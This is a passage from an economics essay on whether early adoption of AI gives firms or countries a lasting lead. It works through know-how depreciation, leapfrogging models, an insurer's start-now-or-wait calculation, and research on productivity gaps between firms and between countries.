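|---|---|---|
| Buildings and other structures | 2.8% | 24 years |
| Equipment | 13.7% | 4.7 years |
| Organization capital (assumed rate) | 15% | 4.3 years |
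| Software, research and artistic works together | 24.4% | 2.5 years |
| Software with a five-year life | 33% | 1.7 years |
| Software with a three-year life | 55% | 0.9 years |

None of these rates is specific to AI. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics measures AI use only implicitly, as part of software. If AI know-how loses value as fast as software with a five-year life, and the early insurer and its rival add equal amounts each year, 14% of the early insurer's lead remains after five years. If the know-how loses 15% of its value a year instead, 44% remains. Some know-how may last longer, since the Indian weaving plants took about nine years to drop half of their new management practices.

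### Leapfrogging

In 1700, income per person was about 50% higher in the Netherlands than in Britain, but by 1820 Britain was ahead. In *Leapfrogging in International Competition*, Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon (1993) proposed that a country's success with one technology can cause it to miss the next. The Dutch had little reason to take up cotton spinning when they were already earning well from shipping, banking and trade.

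Their model has two countries, which they call Britain and America, with equal numbers of workers. Both produce food equally well. In manufacturing, output per worker is A(K), where K is the country's cumulative output with a given technology. Productivity rises with experience, but by less and less, and a country's experience helps all of its own producers but none abroad.

Britain starts with a large lead and makes all the manufactured goods, while America grows food. If people everywhere spend a share μ of their income on manufactured goods, and μ is more than half, British wages are μ/(1−μ) times American wages. Without a new technology, Britain would keep this position, as in Krugman's 1987 model.

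Then a second technology appears. It is better than the first for producers with equal experience, but nobody has any experience with it yet. British producers ignore it and American producers adopt it if

$$\frac{1-\mu}{\mu} < \frac{A_2(0)}{A_1(K)} < 1$$

For example, if μ is 0.6, British wages are 1.5 times American wages. If a British worker makes 100 units with the old technology and any beginner makes 80 with the new one, switching would raise a British producer's labour cost per unit by 25%. An American producer using the new technology would have a unit labour cost 17% below Britain's with the old one, because American wages are lower. America therefore enters the industry and gains experience. Britain's wage advantage drops immediately from 50% to 25%, and it disappears once American workers also make 100 units. If the new technology has enough room for improvement, America moves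 ahead.

British producers don't switch even if they can foresee this. A firm that switched early would pay for the learning while every other British firm shared the benefit, so each waits until the new technology is cheaper.

Brezis and colleagues list four conditions for leapfrogging:

1. Wages are much higher in the leading country than in the follower.
2. Experienced producers find the new technology unproductive at first.
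3. Experience with the old technology is not much use with the new one.
4. The new technology eventually becomes much more productive than the old one.

Leapfrogging is not inevitable. In 1993 the three economists thought Japan might be overtaking the United States, but Japanese output per hour never caught up. *Leapfrogging cycles in international competition* (2015) presents a model in which two countries may overtake each other repeatedly, as long as knowledge crosses borders reasonably well.

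### An early adopter with an old AI system

The first condition doesn't fit AI very well. Low wages help the follower in the model because labour is the only input. An AI system that saves labour is worth more where labour is expensive, so on this point the high-wage leader has the advantage. If a system costs $10,000 a year for each claims handler it replaces, it pays for itself where handlers earn $50,000 but not where they earn $8,000.

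The second condition often fails for AI models as well. Within months, GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT at most of the financial tasks in the comparison, so a bank using BloombergGPT would have had an obvious reason to switch. The condition is more likely to hold for a complete system. If an insurer has spent years fitting its forms, rules and checks to one model's weaknesses, a better model could well make more mistakes at first when put in its place.

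An insurer can also keep much of what it learns, unlike the British producers in the model, so it can accept a bad year with a new system in return for better years later. Established firms may still be slow to innovate because a new product partly replaces profits they already earn. Brezis and colleagues take this separate explanation from research on competition between firms.

### Starting now or waiting two years

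Suppose an insurer can buy an AI claims system today for $2 million. It would have to spend another $2 million on know-how, by cleaning up its records, training staff and redesigning the work. The system would bring in $3 million over two years, after which the insurer would replace it with a better one that sells for $1 million. A firm buying its first system then would have to spend $2 million on know-how, but the insurer would spend less if some of its existing know-how carried over.

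The alternative is to do nothing for two years and then pay $3 million for the new system and the know-how. From then on the insurer is in the same position either way, so only the costs and income up to that point matter. Ignoring interest, they are:

| Know-how that carries over | Net cost of starting now | Cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $4.0m | $3.0m | Wait |
| 25% | $3.5m | $3.0m | Wait |
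| 50% | $3.0m | $3.0m | Equal |
| 75% | $2.5m | $3.0m | Start now |
| 100% | $2.0m | $3.0m | Start now |

More generally, starting now is better if

$$B > S + K_0 - cK_2$$

B is the income from the first two years, S is the price of the first system, K₀ and K₂ are what a beginner pays for know-how now and in two years, and c is the share that carries over.

The insurer pays for the second system whether it starts now or waits, so that system's price doesn't affect the choice. A fall in AI prices is therefore a weaker reason to wait than it seems. Starting now adds the $2 million for the first system, which the insurer uses for only two years. If it could rent an equally useful system for $500,000 instead, starting now would be better even if no know-how carried over.

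A fall in the cost of know-how is a stronger reason to wait. If consultants and software vendors are selling the lessons by the time the second system appears, a beginner might pay only $1 million to learn how to use it. The early insurer's existing know-how then saves it at most $1 million, so it can at best break even by starting now.

Switching also has costs, such as moving data and running two systems side by side. If these total $500,000, the share that has to carry over in the original example rises from 50% to 75%.

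The early insurer may also decide not to switch. Suppose the new system would earn it $800,000 a year more than the old one for three years, or $2.4 million in total. Switching would cost $1 million for the system, $500,000 for the move, and up to $2 million for new know-how, depending on how much of the old know-how carries over. If less than 55% carries over, the insurer is better off keeping its old system. A newcomer has no old system to keep, so it buys the new one and overtakes the early insurer, even though both pay the same wages.

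A company that is overtaken can still make money. If the early insurer keeps its old system, when 25% of its know-how would have carried over to a new one, it makes $3.5 million after costs over the five years, while the newcomer makes $3.9 million.

### What survives a change of model

The best reply to the case for waiting is that much of an early adopter's work has little to do with any particular model. A map of how claims move through the office stays useful when the model changes. So do clean records, a set of settled claims for testing, and the habit of checking a model's answers. The insurer's $2 million of know-how might break down like this, with guessed shares:

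| Spending on know-how | Cost | Share still useful with the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning and organizing records | $0.6m | 90% |
| Test cases and ways of scoring models | $0.4m | 90% |
| New processes and staff habits | $0.5m | 60% |
| Instructions and workarounds for the first model | $0.5m | 10% |

On these figures, about 63% carries over, which is enough to justify starting now if switching adds no cost. If the insurer had spent half its budget on workarounds and divided the rest in the same proportions, only 45% would carry over, and it should have waited.

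The 2025 revision of the international standard for national accounts recommends that countries count data as capital when firms produce it for their own use, because it is often long-lived. *The Impact of Capitalizing Data on Productivity Growth in the U.S* (Samuels, Santiago Calderón and Garner, 2026) applies this to the American economy and finds that such data provided about 8% of all capital services between 2002 and 2024. The paper values data by what firms spend on planning, recording, digitizing, organizing and storing it, which is much of what the insurer pays for when it cleans up its records. But data qualifies as an asset if a firm uses it for more than a year, so the new standard doesn't show that data lasts long enough to protect a lead.

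Cursor's Composer 2.5 partly supports the reply, since Cursor's own tools work with a model that another company built. But Composer 2.5 costs less than the model it rivals, so a company that starts later can buy similar ability for less.

AI may also reduce the value of software that firms have already installed. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code. If programming becomes that much easier for insurers too, a latecomer could cheaply rebuild a claims system that took the early insurer years to develop. The early insurer could also replace its own system more cheaply, so it would be less likely to get stuck with an old one. But its past spending would give it less of an advantage.

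A rival that waits to buy AI can still clean its records and collect test cases now, and both will be useful with whatever model it eventually buys. It does need to use some AI to learn where models go wrong in its own office and to get its staff used to checking them, though a small trial might be enough. Some of the longest-lasting know-how therefore doesn't require an early start.

### Early and late adopters in China

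In *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity*, Zeng, Wang and Sun (2025) compared early and late adopters directly. They studied more than 3,000 listed Chinese companies from 2016 to 2022 and asked whether AI helps more in fields where the technology is already well developed.

They call this "domain AI readiness" and measure it with patents. A technical field scores highly if many patents combine it with AI. A company's score, from 0 to 1, is the average for the fields in which it files patents. Readiness can change quickly. Between 2016 and 2022, machine-tool parts rose from the second-lowest tenth of fields to the highest.

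Each company also has an AI score based on how often its annual reports mention AI, how much it owns in AI-related assets, and the share of its job advertisements that ask for AI skills. Across all companies, a higher AI score was associated with better results the following year when readiness was high than when it was low. This pattern came from changes in the fields themselves, and companies that moved their patenting into readier fields gained no clear benefit. Zeng and colleagues therefore recommend "strategic waiting" in fields that are not ready.

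In an appendix they split the sample. Early adopters are companies that recruited AI staff in 2016 or 2017, and all the others count as late. The benefit from readiness was statistically significant only among the late adopters. Their estimates imply the following differences in revenue per employee for a company whose AI score is one point higher, which is a large difference:

| Readiness of the company's fields | Early adopters | Late adopters |
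|---|---|---|
| Lowest (0) | −2.9% | −7.6% |
| Average for all companies (0.48) | −2.4% | −2.8% |
| Highest (1) | −1.7% | +2.7% |

Late adopters did better than early adopters only where readiness was high. At average readiness the two groups hardly differed, and at the lowest level late adopters did worse.

Even the difference in how much readiness helped is uncertain. Zeng and colleagues did not test it, but calculated from their figures, it is about 1.6 times its standard error, below the usual significance threshold of about 2. The early group is also smaller, with 3,750 yearly observations against 12,667, which makes a significant result harder to find.

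The definitions are also loose. The late group includes companies that may never have adopted AI at all. The keywords for AI include mobile payment and smart parking, and those for AI assets include computers and websites, so a company could score highly for ordinary digital technology. The data end in 2022, before the wide use of general AI models, which may have made it less important for an industry to have its own well-developed AI.

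The study provides some evidence that early adopters help later ones. Businesses filed about 71% of the AI patents, so much of what makes a field ready for AI comes from companies already working on AI there. Research institutions filed another 22%, and increases in their patents in a field tended to come before increases in companies' patents, so a company that waits can benefit from their work too.

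But the study can't show whether early adopters were ahead of late ones. It compares each company with itself in other years, which removes any constant difference between companies. An early adopter that was 20% more productive than its rivals throughout the seven years would look the same as one with no lead.

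## Productivity gaps between firms

Constant differences between companies, which Zeng and colleagues' method removes, are often very large. Syverson's survey of plant-level evidence, *What Determines Productivity?* (2010), reports that in the average American manufacturing industry, the plant at the 90th percentile of TFP (ahead of 90% of its competitors) made 1.92 times as much from the same measured inputs as the plant at the 10th percentile. In an industry whose spread is one standard deviation wider than average, the ratio is about 2.3. These industries are narrow; *The Sources and Consequences of Productivity Differences* (Syverson, 2012) gives saw-blade manufacturing as an example. The figures come from 1977, but economists have found large gaps almost everywhere they have looked.

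Syverson's survey also cites Hsieh and Klenow (2009), who found ratios of about 5 in China and India. Their method gives 3.3 for the United States, so comparing their ratios for China and India with the U.S. figure of 1.92 would overstate the difference. The spread is nonetheless wider in China and India than in the United States, and Klenow (2022) adds that much of it persists over time.

### How economists measure the gap

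To calculate a plant's TFP, economists divide its output by a weighted combination of its inputs:

$$TFP = \frac{Y}{K^{\alpha_k}L^{\alpha_l}M^{\alpha_m}}$$

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and M is materials. Each input's α is the percentage by which output rises when a plant uses 1% more of that input, and economists often estimate it from the input's share of costs. If α for labour is 0.3, a plant with 10% more workers than another, but the same capital and materials, should make about 3% more. Any output beyond that counts as higher TFP.

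Few data sets record how many saw blades a plant made, so researchers usually measure output, Y, as the plant's revenue adjusted for the industry's average price. Price differences between plants can then distort productivity comparisons in either direction. Suppose plant A makes 120 blades from the inputs that plant B needs for 100. If A charges $9 a blade and B charges $10, A's revenue is only 8% higher, although A makes 20% more blades. If B can charge $12 because it has no competitors nearby, B looks 11% more productive than A.

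According to Syverson, measuring output by revenue tends to understate differences in efficiency, because more efficient producers usually charge less. When he, Foster and Haltiwanger measured output in physical units, they found a wider spread in productivity. But physical units don't capture differences in quality. One firm's blades, for example, might cost more because they stay sharp for longer.

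Hsieh and Klenow interpret a gap in revenue per unit of input as a sign of misallocation. In their model, an efficient plant that is free to grow expands and cuts its price until its inputs earn no more than they would elsewhere. If a gap remains, something must be stopping the efficient plant from growing or keeping the inefficient one in business, such as a licensing rule or cheap loans from a state bank. The ratio of 5 therefore can't measure how much more the best Chinese and Indian firms know.

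Syverson calls total factor productivity (TFP) "in some ways a measure of our ignorance". Besides organization capital, it includes the effects of better-trained workers and of newer machines with the same book value as older ones. Errors in the records also widen the measured gaps between firms.

### Do the same firms stay ahead?

An industry can have a wide productivity spread for decades without any firm keeping its lead. If two insurers swap places every few years, the gap between the better and the worse one may never change. Early adopters need to know whether a firm that is ahead today will still be ahead later, which is a separate question from whether the spread is growing.

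Economists can measure how long leads last by regressing each plant's TFP on its TFP a year earlier. Syverson reports coefficients of roughly 0.6 to 0.8, citing his work with Foster and Haltiwanger (2008) and a study by Ábrahám and White (2007). At 0.8, a plant that is 10% above its industry's average this year will be about 8% above it next year. If the lead keeps shrinking at the same rate, its half-life in years is ln 0.5 / ln ρ, where ρ is the coefficient.

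| Coefficient (ρ) | Half-life of a lead | Lead left after 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.4 years | 8% | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 1.9 years | 17% | 3% |
| 0.8 | 3.1 years | 33% | 11% |

At 0.8, leads fade exactly as fast as the early insurer's did when both insurers lost 20% of their know-how a year.

The spread can stay wide while individual leads fade, because new differences keep replacing old ones. One plant finds a better layout, and another loses its best engineer. If σ is the standard deviation of log TFP and *s* is that of each year's new shocks, the spread stays constant when

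$$\sigma^2 = \rho^2\sigma^2 + s^2$$

If TFP follows a bell curve, Syverson's ratio of 1.92 implies that σ is about 0.25. With ρ at 0.8, *s* is about 0.15. A typical plant's productivity would rise or fall by around 15% each year for reasons unrelated to its earlier position.

An early adopter's lead may last longer than a half-life of three years implies. Suppose that 80% of the variation between plants is permanent and 20% is luck that lasts a single year. The coefficient would again be 0.8, but a typical lead would shrink by a fifth in the first year and then stop shrinking. Economists can tell the two cases apart by comparing plants over longer periods. Over five years, the coefficient would be 0.33 if leads fade steadily, but still 0.8 if most differences are permanent. Errors in a single year's accounts have the same effect as one-year luck, so they also make real leads look shorter-lived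 than they are.

In *The Best versus the Rest*, Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal (2019) used company accounts from 24 OECD countries to examine whether leading firms keep their position. They defined frontier firms as the most productive 5% in each industry and year. In services, 48.3% of frontier firms in 2001–2003 had also been at the frontier a year earlier. By 2011–2013, this share had risen to 55.2%.

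If productivity follows a bell curve and leads fade steadily, these shares correspond to coefficients of about 0.79 and 0.84, or half-lives of roughly three and four years. The first coefficient is close to the top of the range for American plants. Leading service firms had become somewhat harder to displace, although nearly half of the places at the frontier still went to new firms each year. The change was smaller in manufacturing.

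### The widening gap

Andrews and colleagues also found that the productivity gap between frontier firms and other firms grew between 2001 and 2013. The table shows average yearly growth in output per worker in log points, each roughly equal to 1%.

| | Frontier firms | Other firms | Growth in the ratio between them over 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 2.8 log points | 0.6 log points | 30% |
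| Services | 3.6 log points | 0.4 log points | 47% |

By 2013 frontier firms produced three to four times as much per worker as other firms. Differences in machinery and other recorded capital explain little of why this gap widened, since total factor productivity (TFP) diverged to a similar degree. In information and communication services, the top 2% of firms even pulled away from the rest of the top 5%, by about 2.2% a year in TFP.

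These figures don't follow a fixed set of leaders, because Andrews and colleagues chose the frontier afresh each year. This could exaggerate the widening, because if firms' results became more erratic, each year's top 5% would look better even though no firm had gained a lasting lead. Andrews and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with productivity averaged over three years, and the gap still widened. They also estimated that frontier firms' higher mark-ups explained less than a third of the divergence in TFP, and only in services.

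Firms further behind in productivity tended to increase it faster, as one would expect if they can copy the leaders. But the extra growth associated with a gap of a given size fell by almost 30% between the late 1990s and 2010–2014. At the slower rate, a laggard takes about 40% longer to close half of its gap. Most of the slowdown had happened by 2007, so the financial crisis can't be the main cause.

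Berlingieri, Calligaris and colleagues (2024) examined the least productive firms in 13 countries from 1995 to 2014 in *Last but Not Least*. These firms caught up, but more slowly in industries that rely heavily on digital technology and skilled workers. The delay was worst in countries where many workers' skills didn't match their jobs, where finance was hard to get, and where firms had low absorptive capacity (little ability to use outside knowledge). Young laggards caught up faster than old ones, according to the OECD's *Laggard firms, technology diffusion and its structural and policy determinants*. This suggests that a new insurer might threaten an early adopter of AI sooner than an old insurer that has been slow to change would.

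*Firm-level Productivity Differences*, which covers 18 countries from 2001 to 2012, also reports a growing productivity gap between firms at the 90th and 10th percentiles. In *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity*, Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2018) found that the spread in both TFP and output per worker rose within US industries.

There is less evidence for recent years. *Rewiring Europe's Productivity Framework* (Van Ark, 2026) describes a growing divide between leading and lagging European firms and says that AI adoption may be making it worse. OECD (2026) reports that TFP growth within the same industry has differed more between countries since 2000, especially in digital-intensive industries, but it compares national industries, not firms. The detailed international studies of firms end between 2012 and 2014, so the widening they found happened before most firms used AI.

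### Possible causes and what they imply for AI

Akcigit and Ates attribute the widening gap to slower diffusion of knowledge from leaders to followers. The slower catch-up that Andrews and colleagues measured fits this explanation. So does their finding that productivity grew more slowly in industries where the gap widened more. On average, the widening was associated with about 0.6 percentage points less productivity growth a year. If the only change had been faster invention by leaders, productivity in those industries should have grown faster.

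Comin and Mestieri, whom Andrews and colleagues cite, find that new technologies now reach each country sooner than they used to, but a smaller share of its firms end up using them. Some firms could therefore keep a lead over others even if no country is far behind in getting the technology.

In *The best versus the rest*, an earlier OECD version of their research, Andrews and colleagues suggest that know-how may be "tacitly held by few, for example, the early adopters", who are still learning while other firms lag. They don't test this possibility. If it is right, early AI adopters should stay ahead for as long as their know-how is hard to put into words. But AI tools can pass on some tacit knowledge, as they did in customer support, so rivals could start catching up faster again once they have the same tools.

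Bessen and De Ridder emphasize that a firm pays to develop its own software once and can then use it for any number of customers, so a large firm gets more from the same spending. Suppose an AI claims system costs $5 million a year to maintain and saves $2 per claim. An insurer with 10 million claims a year gains $15 million, while one with 1 million would lose $3 million. In this case the lead comes from size, and a large latecomer can overtake a small pioneer. The lead also depends on firms having to build the system themselves. If a supplier rents out an equally good system for 50 cents a claim, both insurers save $1.50 per claim.

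Autor and colleagues argue that when customers can easily compare products, a "superstar" firm that is only slightly better may win much of the market. Andrews and colleagues found some support for this. Frontier firms' sales grew faster than other firms', particularly in information and communication services, but their employment didn't. Decker and colleagues found that American firms' hiring had become less responsive to their productivity, especially among young firms.

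If AI strengthens superstar effects, an early adopter with slightly better quality could win a larger share of later production, which is what kept the early factory ahead. But customers who switch easily will also leave an early adopter for a better newcomer.

Part of the widening may also reflect investment that goes unmeasured. Andrews and colleagues' measure of capital includes some software and research but leaves out staff training and developing new ways of working. If frontier firms have been spending more and more on these, their TFP will seem to rise faster than other firms' even if they get no more output from the same total inputs. For AI, the J-curve means that measured gaps between early and late adopters could shrink and then widen while true efficiency stays the same.

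Weak competition can also keep laggards behind. Andrews and colleagues found that the productivity gap in services grew more where governments had done less to remove rules that restrict competition. In legal and accounting services it grew by 3.8% a year, and they estimate that this rate would have been 1.7 percentage points lower if reform had been as fast as in telecommunications. Across the services they studied, slow reform accounted for about 40% of the widening. Unprofitable firms that would normally have closed also became more likely to survive. An AI adopter in a sheltered industry might stay ahead of weaker rivals for years, mainly because they are under little pressure to copy it.

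Andrews and colleagues think several of these causes were at work and say they are hard to separate. They note that some divergence is natural while a general-purpose technology spreads, because firms are still experimenting and the best practice isn't easy to follow. A gap that opened for this reason might close as the best practice becomes clearer.

### Early adoption as a cause

None of these studies sorts firms by when they adopted a technology. Syverson's survey covers many other reasons for productivity differences, including management, workers' skills, incentive pay and the strength of competition. Any of these could make a firm more productive and also lead it to adopt new technology early.

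Suppose a well-run insurer was already 20% more productive than its rival in 2019, and it started using AI in 2023 while the rival waited until 2026. If the gap is still 20% in 2026, the early start hasn't added to the insurer's lead, but only someone who knew about the 2019 gap could tell. Persistent productivity gaps show that rivals can be slow to catch up, as premise 4 requires, but not that early adoption created the gaps.

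## Productivity gaps between countries

In 1820, average income per person was 1.9 times as high in Western countries as in the rest of the world. By 2000 it was 7.2 times as high, even though railways, telephones and tractors had reached poor countries too. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) explains much of this divergence by separating how late a technology arrives in a country from how intensively the country uses it. A country that got its first telephones 30 years after the United States could still end up with as many relative to its income, while one that got them in the same year might never install many.

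### Late arrival and light use

Comin and Mestieri estimated both for 25 technologies, from spinning machinery (1779) to the internet (1983), in 139 countries. In simplified form, a country's use of a technology follows

$$y_t = a + b\,t + c\,\ln(t - \tau - D)$$

Here y is the logarithm of use after adjusting for the country's income, τ is the year of invention, D is the adoption lag in years and *a* reflects intensity of use. For a given technology, b and c are the same in every country. The last term rises steeply just after the technology arrives and then flattens, so a sharply bending curve suggests that the technology arrived recently. Once two countries' curves have straightened, any remaining difference in height reflects how intensively they use the technology.

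The average lag was 42 years, and non-Western countries used a technology about 47% as intensively as Western ones. But lags and intensity have changed in opposite ways. Comin and Mestieri's trend lines imply these values:

| Year of invention | Lag in Western countries | Lag elsewhere | Intensity elsewhere, as a share of the Western level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 37 years | 79 years | 55% |
| 1900 | 20 years | 34 years | 37% |
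| 1983 | 11 years | 14 years | 24% |

The difference in lags has almost disappeared, while the difference in intensity has more than doubled in proportional terms. But individual technologies often depart from the trend, and the year of invention explains only 11% of the variation in intensity outside the West.

Comin and Mestieri put these trends into a model of economic growth. In the model, the income gap between the West and the rest of the world widened by a factor of 2.95 between 1820 and 2000, about three quarters of the actual factor of 3.9. The late arrival of technologies caused around half of the widening in the nineteenth century. In the twentieth century, shrinking lags helped the poorer countries. The gap in 2000 would have been close to its 1820 level if intensity of use had not diverged.

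This is the closest historical parallel to the argument for a lasting AI lead, because it shows that access to a technology doesn't close the gap in using it. An earlier version of the research, Comin and Mestieri's slides *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?* (2014), comes even closer. The slides suggest that the cause was knowledge of how to use technology productively. People gain that knowledge by using new technologies, and it makes the next ones easier to absorb, as in premise 3. Countries that industrialized early and intensively therefore kept pulling away over two centuries.

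This is only a suggestion, however, because the 2017 paper leaves the cause open. The method can't identify the cause, since intensity includes everything that affects one technology in one country. A country may have few cars for reasons that have little to do with accumulated know-how, such as a lack of roads, banks that won't lend to buyers, or railway owners who have persuaded the government to tax cars heavily.

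The pattern may also have changed. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) extended the data in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a study for the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency. For technologies invented before 1990, they too found that intensity of use in developing countries fell further behind with each later invention, by about 0.3% a year. For technologies invented after 1990, it caught up by about 1.2% a year. WIPO's *How Intensively Are New Technologies Used?* gives some reasons why digital technologies might spread more evenly, such as the falling price of smartphones.

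But among the newer technologies, only 2G, 3G and 4G mobile networks produced this result. Fink and colleagues measured them by how many people live within range of a signal, so a village with a 4G mast counts as covered even if nobody there can afford data. The measure also adjusts for income, which probably explains how developing countries could score 135% of the advanced level for 4G. The gap is still wide for technologies measured by actual use. The average country's intensity was 50% of the advanced level for personal computers and 44% for the internet.

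Generative AI reached other countries with hardly any delay. The American share of worldwide traffic fell from over 70% at launch to around 25% within a month. A lasting national lead in AI would therefore have to come from using it more intensively.

### America and Europe after 1995

Countries with similar incomes can also differ in how much they get from a technology. Western Europe had been catching up with American productivity for decades when the trend reversed in the mid-1990s. The table shows yearly growth in output per hour.

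| | 1980–1995 | 1995–2006 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| Europe | 2.3% | 1.4% |

The gap in productivity growth between America and Europe came mostly from industries that use information technology (IT) heavily, such as retail and wholesale, even though computers cost roughly the same in both places. Among makers of computers and chips, productivity grew about as fast in Europe as in America.

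The United States may have been a better place to use computers, with tougher competition, lighter regulation, more graduates and a bigger market, or American firms may have been better at using them anywhere. Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen (2012), in *Americans Do IT Better*, separated these explanations by studying American-owned businesses in Britain. The British branch of an American retailer hires British staff, obeys British law and sells to British customers. If it gets more from its computers than the British branch of a French retailer does, location is unlikely to be the reason. The comparison with other multinationals matters because firms that expand abroad tend to be more productive than those that stay at home.

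In official records on more than 11,000 British establishments (individual shops, offices or factories) from 1995 to 2003, American-owned establishments had considerably more IT per employee than those of other multinationals in the same industry. They also got more from it in industries that use IT heavily, where a 10% increase in IT capital per worker went with about 0.5% more output per worker at American-owned establishments and 0.1% more at others. These estimates compare each establishment with itself over time, so they don't simply reflect American firms owning better sites. In other industries, there was no clear difference in how much establishments got from IT.

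Other multinationals from outside Europe showed no such advantage, so the extra difficulty of expanding from far away doesn't explain it. American-owned establishments also didn't appear unusually good at using other inputs, which they would have if they were just charging higher prices.

Before being taken over, establishments that American firms bought were no better at using IT than those that other buyers chose. They became better after the takeover, but only from the second year. This fits the idea that a new owner has to reorganize the work before computers raise productivity, as factory owners once did with electric motors. The evidence is limited, with only 261 yearly observations from before the takeovers, and the change from before to after is only marginally significant.

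To find out what the American owners were doing differently, Bloom and colleagues studied 720 firms in seven European countries. Interviewers had asked managers open questions about their work and scored the answers without telling the managers they were being scored. American firms scored highest on "people management", which covers hiring, promoting and rewarding good employees and dealing with poor ones. IT was more productive in firms with high people-management scores, whoever owned them. After accounting for this relationship, the extra return to IT at American-owned firms fell by more than half and was no longer statistically significant. Other kinds of management, such as setting targets, had no comparable effect.

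The larger gains that American-owned establishments get from IT could account for about half of the difference in productivity growth between the United States and Europe. In the industries that use IT heavily, each 1% of growth in IT capital added 0.037% more to output per worker at American-owned establishments than at others. IT capital was growing by about 22% a year on both sides, so the American advantage in these industries was about 0.8 percentage points a year. Those industries employ about half of all workers, so the effect on the whole economy would be about 0.4 points, while the actual difference was at least 0.8.

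That estimate is very uncertain. The statistical margin of error alone runs from 0.1 to 0.7 points. The calculation also assumes that a typical firm in Ohio uses computers as effectively as an American multinational in Britain does, which seems optimistic.

### How long the American gain lasted

The faster American growth lasted about a decade. Bloom and colleagues think it may have ended because IT prices fell more slowly after 2005. But a return to normal growth doesn't remove a lead a country has already gained. Mario Draghi's report for the European Commission, *The Future of European Competitiveness* (2024), puts labour productivity in the European Union at 95% of the American level in 1995 and below 80% in recent years.

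Draghi's report also finds that without the technology sector, European productivity would have grown about as fast as American productivity over the past twenty years. If so, the American lead in using IT persisted but stopped growing, and the productivity gap later widened mainly because of the companies that make the technology. Likewise, a country could gain a great deal from having the leading AI companies even if its insurers and hospitals used AI no better than those abroad.

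Some of the difference may have nothing to do with technology. European labour reforms brought less skilled people into work, which lowers average productivity even if existing workers are as productive as before. Location may also affect productivity through management. Bloom and colleagues think American firms manage people differently partly because they face more competition at home, can hire more graduates and have more freedom to dismiss staff. Local rules might allow a European firm to copy only some of their practices.

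American firms don't seem to have gained their advantage by using computers early. A productivity mission in 1947 had already named efficient management as the most significant American advantage, and cheap computers apparently made it more valuable. The episode is good evidence for premise 1, that returns depend on complementary know-how, but weak evidence for premise 2, that early use builds that know-how. If AI follows the same pattern, it would favour countries with well-run firms over countries that merely start early. Bloom and colleagues predicted in 2012 that another wave of rapid technological change could benefit American firms in the same way.

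### Management and national productivity

Differences in management may explain part of the productivity gap between countries. *Management as a Technology?* (Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, 2016) compares management scores for over 11,000 firms in 34 countries, among which the United States had the highest average. It assumes that raising a country's score by one standard deviation (a measure of how much firms typically differ) would raise its total factor productivity by 10%. Greece scored 1.3 standard deviations below the United States, so on that assumption, matching the US average would raise Greece's productivity by 13%, closing about a third of the gap between the two countries.

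| Country | Share of the TFP gap with the United States that management accounts for |
|---|---|
| France | 52% |
| Italy | 49% |
| Sweden | 44% |
| Ghana | 10% |
| Zambia | 6% |
| Average | 30% |

Other ways of handling the data gave averages between 20% and 50%, and an earlier review, *The New Empirical Economics of Management* (Bloom, Lemos and colleagues, 2014), put the share at about a quarter. All these figures depend on how much better management is assumed to raise productivity. If a one-standard-deviation improvement raised it by 5%, the average share would be 15%. The Indian weaving experiment gives some support to the assumed effect, but it covered one industry in one country, which is a narrow basis for comparing countries as different as France and Zambia.

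The scores also help explain how firms' leads add up to a national lead, as premise 6 requires. Suppose two countries each have one insurer that settles 12 claims per worker a day and another that settles 8. In the first country, each insurer employs half of the workers, so the national average is 10. In the second, the better insurer employs three quarters of them, so the average is 11. The second country is 10% more productive even though its insurers have no more know-how than the first country's.

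A management score one standard deviation higher went with 268 extra employees at an American firm but only 68 at a southern European one. Tariffs and strict employment rules seem to weaken this link between good management and size. The weaker link accounts for about 30% of the management deficit between the countries studied and the United States. A country could therefore have excellent early adopters of AI and gain little from them if they can't expand.

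Bloom and colleagues also estimate that managerial know-how loses value faster than machines and buildings do. If they are right, a national lead in management that has lasted since the 1940s must have been continually renewed, because the original know-how would have lost its value by now. Competition and education could plausibly renew it, since firms in more competitive industries and firms close to a university or business school had higher management scores. An early start with AI would not by itself give a country either of these.

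### Countries that caught up

Countries that are behind can catch up. In *Unconditional Convergence in Manufacturing* (2013), the economist Dani Rodrik found that the further behind a manufacturing industry was, the faster its output per worker grew. This held across 118 countries, whatever their policies or institutions. The gap closed by about 2.9% a year, a rate that would halve it in roughly 24 years. Whole economies didn't converge this way, because poor countries employ few people in manufacturing and move workers into it slowly.

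Rodrik's result suggests that know-how spreads fairly well between countries in manufacturing, where factories can buy foreign machines and often compete with foreign producers. Insurers and hospitals face much less foreign competition. Much of the work that firms now give to AI is in services, so catching up in AI may be harder than the manufacturing result suggests.

More recently, whole economies have begun to converge as well. Fink and colleagues cite Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian (2021), who describe a "new era" since the mid-1990s in which poorer countries have grown faster than richer ones, and who attribute this to faster growth in poorer countries, not just to a slowdown in rich ones. In *Converging to Convergence* (2021), Michael Kremer, Jack Willis and Yang You also found a trend towards convergence since 1990, and found that poorer countries' education, policies and institutions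 had become more like those of rich countries over the same period. Income can evidently converge for reasons other than technology. Fink and colleagues note that the intensity of technology use began to converge at about the same time, but they don't claim that one caused the other.

This convergence may already have weakened. The World Bank's *The Great Reversal* (2024) reported that in half of the 75 poorest countries, income per person grew more slowly than in wealthy economies between 2020 and 2024. Those years include the pandemic, so they may be a poor guide to the longer trend.

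Japan and South Korea are the clearest cases of countries closing a large gap. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that Japanese income per person rose from about a fifth of the American level in 1950 to about four fifths in 1990. South Korea's rose from about a tenth in 1960 to over 60% by 2008. Both countries relied heavily on imported machines and licensed foreign designs, and restricted foreign ownership for a long time.

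Comin and Mestieri count Japan as a Western country. This makes sense for comparing today's rich countries with the others, but it removes the most successful latecomer from the group that fell behind. Grouping countries by how rich they eventually became makes early leads look more durable than they were.

Even so, the fastest large catch-ups took about forty years, and neither country fully closed the gap in that time. An AI lead that faded at that pace would eventually disappear, but it could still affect competition between countries for several decades.

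### American-owned plants abroad

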